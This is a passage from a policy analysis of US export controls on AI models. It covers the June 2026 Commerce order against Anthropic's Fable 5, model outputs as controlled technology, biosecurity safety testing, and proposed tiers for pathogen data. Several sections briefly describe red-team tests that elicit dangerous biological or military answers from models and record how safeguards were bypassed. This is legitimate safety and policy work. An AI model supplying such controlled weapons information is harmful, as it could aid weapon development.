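Commerce's best reply on the question of release concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce much of a model from its answers, providing them starts to look like handing over the technology. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares the answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes even though an engineer can work backwards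 from it to source code, slowly and imperfectly. The comparison is convincing for someone who asks a few questions, but less so for a laboratory that asks millions. Still, distillation would justify limits on bulk querying, not a ban on every foreign user.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's individual answers can be technology. If an answer contains instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions may be information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the user has plainly received them. This is probably Commerce's strongest argument, because Commerce would not have to show that users receive the model itself. In biology, if a foreign student got an unpublished method for growing a listed pathogen from a model, the company running the model might have exported technology, even if the model itself was uncontrolled.

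The theory still does not justify the June order very well, because the theory covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning all use, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's filters let too many of those answers through, and Anthropic disagreed with Commerce about that. The letter also referred to the models themselves, not to their answers.

The essay's suggestion that Fable 5 might fall under the exclusion for published software because so many people used it is also a weak argument against the order. The exclusion covers software that people can obtain and pass on, and nobody outside Anthropic and its hosts could obtain Fable 5. A challenger would struggle to argue both that users never received the model and that Anthropic had published it.

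Sanctions law would not have been easier for the government to use. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It also employed developers in Canada, whom the order barred directly. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also claims no existing export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud.

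Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. The court never ruled on that question or on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could try the same theory again.

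### Effects on researchers and biomedical users

No study appears to have measured how the shutdown affected researchers, and there are few individual accounts. The most detailed, Legion's, concerns software development. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, but gave no examples. The four House members mentioned scientific research and healthcare among the fields that use advanced AI, but did not name a project that had stopped.

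Biomedical users probably lost little. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model, because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon. In August Anthropic reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent, but it still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design and considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Biologists could have used the model for programming or statistics in June, but it had been available for only three days when it disappeared, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

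*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. The order probably did not cause the biology restrictions, since Anthropic had imposed them at launch. But the coding restrictions came from the filter that Anthropic added to resolve the dispute. For scientists who use AI mainly to write code, those restrictions may have been a longer-lasting nuisance than the shutdown.

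### What 18 days can show about overcompliance

Satellite companies often gave up lawful exports because they could not tell what the rules covered. Anthropic knew whom the order covered but could not tell those people apart from its other users, so American citizens and permanent residents lost access to Fable 5 even though they could lawfully have used it throughout. This overcompliance is hard to call excessive caution, because the company had no warning and faced criminal penalties. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

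The episode is good evidence that a company cannot suddenly apply a nationality rule to an online service with a huge number of users. With several months to prepare, Anthropic might have asked users for identity documents, though this would have cost money and reduced users' privacy. It would then have had to decide what to do about people who refused.

The partial release was more practical. Commerce approved particular organisations and included their foreign employees in the exemption, so Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to them without sorting their staff by nationality. Commerce had made a similar choice in 2022, when it exempted deemed exports from its controls on advanced chips.

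It is too early to know whether the order made other companies more cautious. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Nobody appears to have surveyed how many followed this advice, or whether any kept foreign staff away from AI tools the order did not cover.

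Foreign customers may also respond slowly. Alcatel did not market its ITAR-free satellite until three years after the 1999 transfer. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), published two days after the order, presented the order as a reason for countries to have their own AI, much as European firms had offered satellites without American parts. But it was an opinion column and is not evidence of lost sales.

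The shutdown would be difficult to study statistically because all users lost access on the same day, leaving no unaffected group of Fable 5 users for comparison, and three days of earlier use is too short a baseline. The episode also does not show how long Commerce would take to license access to a model or how often it would refuse, because Lutnick ended the dispute by removing the license requirement.

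### Rules since June

By early December 2026 Commerce had issued no general rule on access to AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *News and Updates* lists none. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of the most capable models. For the time being, he pointed to a 2 June executive order that asks agencies to set up a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would also get it early. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not take part, which puts pressure on them to join.

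Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which BIS would publish technical thresholds under a temporary classification number. Developers could then check their models against those thresholds before release, and all developers would face the same standard.

BIS did issue a rule on remote access on 19 November, but it concerns computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing capacity. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, and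 BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

A Chinese company that rents servers abroad to train its own model could lose access to them under this rule, but the rule does not restrict a Chinese scientist who sends questions to an American model. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export. The rule also formally abolished the classification number for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

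## Biological AI models and their safety tests under export rules

The Commerce Department's control list appears to have no entry for AI models of any kind, now that BIS has repealed the one for model weights. But it does cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, knowledge of how to produce them, software for DNA synthesis machines, and instruments whose measurements can be used to train AI. A biological model can therefore come under control because of the information it contains or outputs.

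### Pathogens, DNA software and laboratory instruments

The EAR control pathogens such as Nipah virus and the 1918 pandemic influenza strain, and toxins such as ricin. They also control unpublished information about how to produce them, as Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025). The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and technical data about them. Under catch-all rules, even unlisted software and technology can need a licence if they are going to a biological weapons programme, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

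In October 2021 BIS added software for machines that build DNA to its export control list. It explained in the Federal Register (2021) that someone with this software could make a pathogen or toxin without first acquiring the organism or its controlled genetic material. The entry covers only software that is designed for a listed synthesiser or assembler and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. An AI model that only proposes DNA sequences is therefore not covered, though one built to run a listed synthesiser might be.

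One commenter objected that the words "capable of" could cover software written for other purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that a control on software designed specifically to make pathogens would have been far too narrow. Another commenter worried about research with allies, and BIS answered that exporting the software to countries in the Australia Group generally requires no licence. The group's members, 42 countries and the European Union, keep common controls against chemical and biological weapons, and they had agreed to control this software too. At the time, BIS usually adopted controls through international agreements of this kind, as it had for all but one of the 37 other technologies it had controlled since 2018. In April 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also proposed controls on automated peptide synthesisers, which assemble short chains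 of amino acids.

In January 2025, BIS added some laboratory instruments to its export controls because it was worried about the data they produce. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells, if they are designed for spectral analysis or have at least 26 detectors or channels. It also covers mass spectrometers specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, which analyses proteins whole instead of cutting them up first. BIS feared that some countries would use the data to train AI for military purposes such as enhancing human performance, connecting brains to machines and possibly making biological weapons.

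Exporters need a licence to send these instruments anywhere outside a group of close allies, unless an exception applies. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) explains that BIS applies a presumption of denial to China and some other countries. BIS expected about 1,170 more licences a year, roughly as many as it handles for deemed exports. It estimated the added work at 580 hours, or half an hour per licence. That estimate covers filling in the form, but not the time spent working out whether an instrument is on the list or any sales lost to foreign rivals.

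The rule covers the machines and the knowledge needed to develop or produce them, but not the data the machines produce. A Chinese company that cannot buy a listed cytometer can therefore still train its model on measurements that American laboratories publish, unless the data are also restricted.

### The model-weights control of January 2025

BIS published its control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the day before the instrument rule took effect. The AI Diffusion Rule also sorted countries into three tiers. The control applied to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had used about 10^26 computing operations or more. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

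BIS exempted all models with published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. A published model that a company trained further in private was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

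These thresholds were a poor fit for biology, where a model may be dangerous because of its data rather than the amount of computing used to train it. Suppose a company had trained a published model for a further 10^24 operations on unpublished experiments about how viruses spread. That is one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount of extra training that could have triggered the control. This entry would not have required a licence to export the weights, however good the model had become at designing viruses.

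Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a cloud company that helped train a controlled model for a customer based outside certain countries was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer then exported the weights without a licence, the cloud company risked liability for aiding the violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters 120 days, until mid-May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. That month it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS repealed it on 19 November 2026, so there is almost no experience of what licensing weights costs or prevents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that dropping the rule did not reduce BIS's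 legal authority, which it used in June 2026 for its order against Anthropic.

### Why publishing a model takes it out of the rules

Suppose two laboratories train identical protein-design models on data about viruses. One posts its weights on a public website, where anyone can download them and pass them on. The weights then count as published, so the EAR no longer cover them, whatever the model can design. The other keeps its weights on its own servers, so they remain subject to the EAR, but it does not necessarily need a licence to share them.

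Whether a biological AI model needs an export license depends on how closely it is tied to a listed item. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann explains the tests in the international standards, which the American rules resemble. A model can count as software, which is controlled if a list names it or if someone specially designed or modified it to develop, produce or use a listed item. It can also count as technology, which is controlled only if it is "required" for the properties that put the item on the list. A general protein model probably meets neither test because it has so many other uses. A model trained on a company's unpublished data to increase the yield of a listed toxin might meet the technology test.

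Many models will fall between these two. Brockmann suggests looking at how the developer prepared the training data, since selecting and labelling data for a purpose shows what the model is meant to do. This approach works better for a narrow tool than for a model trained on every available genome, which could learn about dangerous viruses without anyone intending it.

Under the EAR's published exclusion, a developer that keeps a dangerous model private has more legal duties than one that releases it to everyone. The exclusion is usually justified on the grounds that controlling something anyone can obtain is futile. That is true after publication, but the EAR generally let the developer decide whether to publish.

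A private model's answers can also be controlled, even if the model was trained only on public sources. The Law Reform Institute gives several reasons in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and showing an answer to one user does not publish it. The ITAR also recognise fewer ways of making information public than the EAR, so material from a website may not count as public under the ITAR.

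The institute tested publicly available models from four American developers on several categories of military items, with help from an expert who used to classify such items for the State Department. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category, and the testers did not need jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check the answers. They kept the categories secret, so readers cannot tell whether the models gave controlled answers about biology.

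The institute thinks that if such an answer reaches a foreigner, the exporter is the company running the model, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties do not require proof of intent, so a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. But an answer that does not work is hardly information "necessary" to produce a toxin, and the company may not be able to tell whether an answer works without testing it in a laboratory.

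### Safety tests with foreign experts

AI companies try to obtain dangerous answers when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe, testers ask short factual questions, hold long conversations about weapon design, and have the model plan how to acquire a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. In some tests, they ask it to engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for new threats. The testers record the dangerous answers and how easily they got around the safeguards.

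Those records can be controlled technology. Companies keep them confidential because they are dangerous, so the exclusion for published information does not apply. A tester who shows one to a foreign colleague in the same office may be exporting it. The people who can judge the answers are often foreigners. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in DNA order screening and helped to fix them. Its authors worked in the United States, Switzerland and Britain.

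The cases of three experts in San Francisco illustrate how the rules differ. In each case, the company has the results of two private tests, one containing a new method for producing ricin and the other explaining how to modify anthrax for military use.

| Expert | Ricin method (EAR) | Military anthrax (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen | May need no licence, since Britain is in the Australia Group | Needs State Department authorization |
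| South African citizen | Probably needs a Commerce licence | Needs State Department authorization |
| Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen | Treated as Canadian, so may need no licence | Treated as an export to both Canada and China, so the arms embargo applies |

The EAR let exporters send certain biological technologies to Australia Group countries without a licence, so the British expert can often see results, but South Africa is not in the group. The EAR also have an exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence, but it covers only official use, so it would not help a South African working for a commercial testing firm.

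The ITAR are stricter. They exempt some exports to Britain, Canada and Australia, but not information about biological agents. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax could need authorization. If the test had covered only the natural bacterium, the EAR would probably apply instead, and the British expert might need no licence. Testers cannot always know in advance whether the model's answers will include information about weaponisation.

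Bloomfield and colleagues open their essay with the difficulty of employing experts from Canada, Britain and the European Union, all of which belong to the Australia Group. The EAR are a smaller obstacle for these experts than that opening suggests, as Bloomfield and colleagues later acknowledge. The ITAR are a bigger obstacle, but only for tests that produce information about military agents, and nobody appears to have counted how many do.

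Licences also take time. Bloomfield and colleagues say a first authorisation can take a month or more, whereas companies try to finish testing within weeks. But both departments can authorise repeated transfers to named people for several years. A company with a stable team could apply once, before it had a model to test, and the delay would mainly affect experts it brought in at short notice.

Companies could instead exclude foreigners from the tests. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as using only US citizens, but the law would also allow permanent residents and refugees, so a citizens-only team would exclude more people than the law requires. Just Security suggests a less drastic solution for employees, a technology control plan like those universities and defence contractors already use. The company would record who used its internal models, limit access to controlled results and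 train its staff. It would still need a licence before showing a foreign employee anything that requires one.

Even an all-American team faces some legal uncertainty. The EAR forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide services they know may help someone develop biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that prompting a model for information about such weapons during a genuine safety test should not count as providing such a service, but they want BIS to confirm this because fear of prison may drive researchers to other work.

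### OpenAI's request and the proposed exemption

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. It asked for general authorizations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. The essay cites no other evidence from a company. OpenAI would benefit from the change, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any test that OpenAI or another company delayed or cancelled.

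Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Commerce and State first publish guidance on which licences suit safety tests, and promise to answer applications by a fixed deadline. The departments would then create matching exemptions under the EAR and the ITAR, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The exemptions might cover only people from low-risk countries. Organisations would have to screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits.

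The State Department's 2002 exemption for university space researchers left out the companies and federal laboratories they worked with. An exemption for AI model developers alone would have the same weakness, because AI companies hire outside testers such as Deloitte and work with government institutes abroad.

BIS could have acted on OpenAI's request in its November 2026 rule on AI and chips, but the main changes Morrison Foerster lists do not include an exemption for safety testing.

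Bloomfield and colleagues want only a limited exemption from export law for companies. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreigner, its developer may be liable, which gives it a reason to find out what the model can do before releasing it. But testing can also hurt the company, because the records would show that it knew about a danger. That matters most in criminal cases, where prosecutors have to prove a guilty state of mind, as they did with Roth. In civil cases, a company gains little by avoiding tests, since it can be fined even if it didn't know about the danger. A good exemption would therefore protect the sharing of test results but leave the company liable for the information its released model gives the public.

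### After the weights are public

Licensing a model's answers and test results depends on a company controlling access to the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control once they publish the weights. Khawam writes that export controls can still work after that, but "only at the right chokepoints".

Biology has an advantage here over cybersecurity, because a harmful design is only information until someone makes it. A user can download a model anonymously but still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to make what it designs. The 2021 software control already applies at the making stage. *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* (Dress, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a biology and security researcher urged a Commerce advisory committee to extend controls to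 laboratory robots and to cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely. Both could help someone who has a design but little laboratory skill.

Controls on computing are less promising. The November 2026 rule on data centres applies only above a high threshold, and adapting a published biological model may take far less computing. Chip controls are better suited to slowing the development of large new models than to stopping the misuse of existing ones.

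The government could also require a licence before a developer publishes its weights. American courts might consider this a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Another essay in Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States. A security review before publication would deal with the second objection, because it could consider American users as well as foreign ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce serious risks just as other developers do.

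American rules on publication would not stop Chinese developers from publishing models. Uren (2026) reported in a July Lawfare newsletter that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, and that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models. Listing a company would not stop anyone from downloading models it had already published. Chinese export restrictions would do more to limit the supply of new models.

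### Licences by nationality and vetted organisations

For private models, a government can approve organisations instead of checking each user's nationality. Commerce did this when it exempted named partners and their foreign staff from its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The government's voluntary scheme for early access by "trusted partners" takes the same approach. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers.

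For biology, nationality is a crude measure of risk. Requiring a deemed-export licence for a Canadian virologist does nothing about an American who wants to make a weapon, because Americans do not need a licence. An organisation can show that it has a biosafety programme, screens its employees and records how they use the model, and these precautions guard against misuse by anyone. This approach also suits laboratories, because colleagues can discuss an answer without first checking each other's nationality.

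Nationality matters more if the main concern is a foreign government. An employee with family in an authoritarian country may be vulnerable to pressure that the employer cannot detect. Even then, current citizenship is a weak guide, as the Deemed Export Advisory Committee argued.

Approving organisations has its own drawbacks. A university with a compliance office can complete an application more easily than a small company or a laboratory in a poor country, just as prime contractors coped with satellite licensing better than small suppliers. The government can also favour some applicants without explaining why, and a developer cannot easily challenge a classified threshold.

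Foreign laboratories may still be left out. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the June exemption otherwise released Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions. A British researcher employed by one of them could use the model, but one doing the same work in London could not unless their British employer was also approved. If Commerce wants allied laboratories to help find dangerous abilities in biological models, it will have to approve organisations abroad and find a way to check their security.

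## Limits on access to pathogen and human sequence data

A developer that has published a biological model cannot stop other people from training it further. That training requires data, however, and governments could restrict the data. Since April 2025, the United States has limited China's and five other countries' access to Americans' genetic data. These limits protect information about people and do not cover viruses. A proposal published in February 2026 would restrict new data on dangerous pathogens, regardless of who requests it, because an AI model could learn harmful skills from it.

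### The Justice Department's rule on Americans' data

The Justice Department's rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025, carries out an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. It limits deals that would give China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025), the rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 US persons, or to other "'omic" data, such as measurements of proteins, on more than 1,000. It also covers blood and tissue samples from which someone could derive such data.

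Occidental College's staff guidance, *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, says the rule "functions like an export control", but the rule defines foreigners differently. The Justice Department's list of "covered persons", quoted by the University of Washington, consists of companies based in the six countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered persons, foreigners who mainly live there, and foreigners who work for a covered person. Anyone in the United States counts as a US person, including a citizen of one of the six countries, according to an example in the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston is therefore a US person under this rule but a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

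The rule does not affect most academic sharing. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) explains that the rule covers only commercial dealings, in which someone pays or gives something else of value for the data. Researchers had asked for an exemption for international projects without federal money, and the department refused partly because the rule already excluded unpaid sharing. The regulation's text on CustomsMobile exempts work under federal grants and contracts. It also exempts many clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and data that a foreign regulator requires before approving a drug, as long as the company removes patients' names.

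Some commenters warned that the rule would cut drug companies off from valuable expertise in the six countries. The Department of Justice replied that the rule was meant to limit such dealings with those countries, and that nobody had shown the expertise was unavailable elsewhere. The commenters supplied little evidence of the cost, and the department did not measure it.

### Closed databases at the National Institutes of Health

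The exemption for federal grants would have left most NIH-funded research unaffected. But NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 2 April and effective on 4 April, barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases, which researchers must apply to use. The ban covers any amount of data, even if no money changes hands. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* points out that the Justice Department had said an American researcher could share data with a colleague in one of these countries if the arrangement was not commercial. NIH did not tell the outlet whether American scientists could still send data from the controlled-access databases to their Chinese colleagues.

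Eligibility to apply for the data also depends on where the applicant's institution is located, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply, but an American at a university in Beijing cannot.

The ban closed 21 databases to the six countries and halted projects that used them with collaborators there, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025). One was SEER, which records cancer cases across the United States. Researchers in mainland China published 1,566 papers using SEER between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019. These counts don't measure how much research they have lost. In Yicai Global's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects*, a neuroscientist at an American university said the overall effect would be limited because many medical researchers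 do not need the data.

Researchers could measure the ban's effect by comparing SEER-based papers from China with those from Japan or South Korea, before and after April 2025. They would need several years of data, because some Chinese teams had probably finished their analysis before the ban.

In September 2025 NIH extended its restrictions to human tissue and other samples that researchers collect, store or use with its funding. Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025) notes that NIH also expected scientists to recognise the risks of sharing samples from previously funded projects. That December NIH proposed revising its main policy on genomic data to fit the new restrictions.

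### The halt to foreign subawards

On 1 May 2025 NIH restricted foreign subawards, the payments through which American universities often share a grant with a foreign partner. The restriction affected allies as much as rivals. NIH (2025) said that some universities had not reported these payments accurately. UC Santa Cruz's *May 1* (2025) quotes the policy, under which NIH would make no new or renewed award that included a foreign subaward and would not let existing projects add one. A university could move the money to other work, find an American partner or negotiate an end to the project.

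In July NIH gave existing studies of human subjects another option, because stopping a clinical trial suddenly could endanger patients. NIH could move the foreign partner's money from the main grant to a separate award. In September it announced a new application structure for international projects.

There is more evidence of disruption from this policy than from the database ban. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-supported scientists that the health news outlet STAT published in March 2026, 25 per cent said the change had affected their research a great deal or a fair amount, and another 20 per cent said a little. These are the scientists' own judgements and do not show how many studies or papers were lost. The policy also cut off money to partners in every foreign country, so the survey is a poor guide to the effects of restricting data alone.

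The table shows how differently the rules treat three researchers.

| Researcher | Justice Department rule | NIH databases | NIH subawards under the May 2025 policy | Export rules for controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a university in Boston | Counts as a US person | May apply | Not affected | Sharing is a deemed export to China |
| Canadian citizen living and working in Beijing | Covered person | Barred | University cannot receive one | Sending it is an export to China |
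| British citizen at a university in London | Not covered | May apply | University cannot receive one | Sending it is an export to Britain |

### Five levels for pathogen data

The rules on human data would not stop anyone from training a model on viral data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which would limit access to pathogen data according to what a model could learn from them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* the same month, presents a version of the proposal. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales are separate, so an experiment in a level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

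The table combines the workshop paper's levels with the access rules of the *Science* version. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, summarises those rules.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
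| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Registered users, with monitoring |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with a verified identity and institution |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatments | Users with approval for a particular project |
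| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural ones | Users who pass screening, with government review of what they produce |

The top two levels would rely on trusted research environments, secure computer systems where researchers run their code on the data without downloading it. Staff check the results before releasing them. England already uses such a system, OpenSAFELY, for health records. Training a large AI model there would be harder because it needs far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems have not done this. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Operators of these environments would have to stop users from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

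The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. Viral sequences that are already public would stay public, since copies exist all over the world. An estimated 1 per cent of biological data would be restricted, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's page for an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal.

Bloomfield and colleagues designed the procedure to address complaints about NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data and give applicants little chance to appeal. Under the proposal, a scientist would classify a dataset before starting to collect it, ideally with a simple online tool. A local or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Scientists requesting access to data would have the same rights. The paper does not say how long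 the deadline should be, which makes the delay the system would add impossible to estimate.

A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules. The rules would specify virus families, the traits an experiment measures and the amount of data, so scientists would not have to guess what a committee might consider dangerous. They would apply to companies as well as government grantees. If Congress did not act, NIH could begin with its own grantees, but Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will fail in the long run unless other countries with major biology laboratories adopt similar rules.

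### How much a model loses without viral data

The proposal assumes that a model trained without certain data will be worse at the tasks it would have learned from them. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, excluded many viral sequences from the training data for safety reasons, and both models did poorly on tests involving viruses. The Evo 2 result is hard to interpret because nobody had trained the same model with the viral data included.

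In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in another family of models, training versions that differed only in whether they had seen viral proteins. The filtered versions were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but nearly as good as the unfiltered ones on other proteins. The difference was greater in larger models. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. The researchers concluded that filtering is moderately effective, but that its effect does not last against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

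Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook co-wrote the study and also worked on the BDL proposal. The result supports part of their case, because a developer's decision to leave out data achieves little if anyone can download the data and train the model on them. Restricting access to the data would make that harder. But the proposal exempts existing data, so it would not prevent people from retraining a model on the many viral sequences that are already public.

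The experiments also provide better evidence about the lightly controlled BDL-1 data than about BDL-3 or BDL-4, because they removed viral sequences, whereas the upper levels mainly cover functional data, which link a change in a virus to a change in what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs functional data to learn the most dangerous skills, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a living body. They concede that some models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way. A direct test would be to train models with and without functional data and compare them on the same tasks. Even then, a lower score on a prediction test would not show how much harder it had become to make a dangerous virus.

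### The early months of Covid-19

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (Stephen Turner, 2026) applies the proposal to January 2020. Turner admires the proposal but worries about how it would work in an outbreak. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories worldwide were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March.

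Much of the data from that work could have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4, because it concerned how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies. The *Science* version of the proposal lets expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. Turner objects that a panel would have had to decide in January, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before the panel had met. A delay of a few weeks could have slowed the development of vaccines and tests.

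The workshop paper partly answers this by saying that policymakers "should remove BDL restrictions" on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone would still have to decide whether an outbreak is significant. The first genome would also have been less of a problem than the later experiments, since BDL-1 requires only registration and monitoring. Even those requirements, however, would have slowed the immediate worldwide sharing that took place.

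One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically once doctors confirm a set number of human cases, and let the panel reimpose them on particular experiments. The Justice Department's rule on human data works somewhat like this, because it exempts sharing under the International Health Regulations and several influenza agreements. But nobody can recall pathogen data once they are released, so a false alarm would make some dangerous data public permanently.

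Turner raised another problem in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which concerns a separate plan to limit access to biological AI tools. University promotion committees reward scientists for releasing their work openly, and few would give the same credit for a restricted release. The same is probably true of datasets, so some young researchers might avoid projects whose data they could not publish.

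### When a restricted dataset becomes a deemed export

Suppose a Boston laboratory studies how mutations affect Nipah virus's ability to infect human cells. The virus is on the Commerce Department's control list, and one member of the team is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If the laboratory intends to publish all its results, the fundamental research exclusion covers them and she can see everything.

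If a new law placed the data in BDL-3, the laboratory could no longer share them freely. The data would then not count as published and would probably lose the fundamental research exclusion too, so they would be subject to the EAR.

Whether the laboratory needs a licence depends first on whether the data are technology "required" to develop or produce the listed virus. A plain list of sequences might not be, but measurements showing which changes make the virus more infectious are more likely to be. If the data qualify, showing them to the Chinese researcher is an export to China, and the laboratory may need a licence from BIS even though the data committee has approved her. It might not need one to show them to a British colleague.

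Human genetic data rarely cause this difficulty. NIH's controlled-access data are also unpublished, but a patient's genome seldom contains information on how to make an item on the control list.

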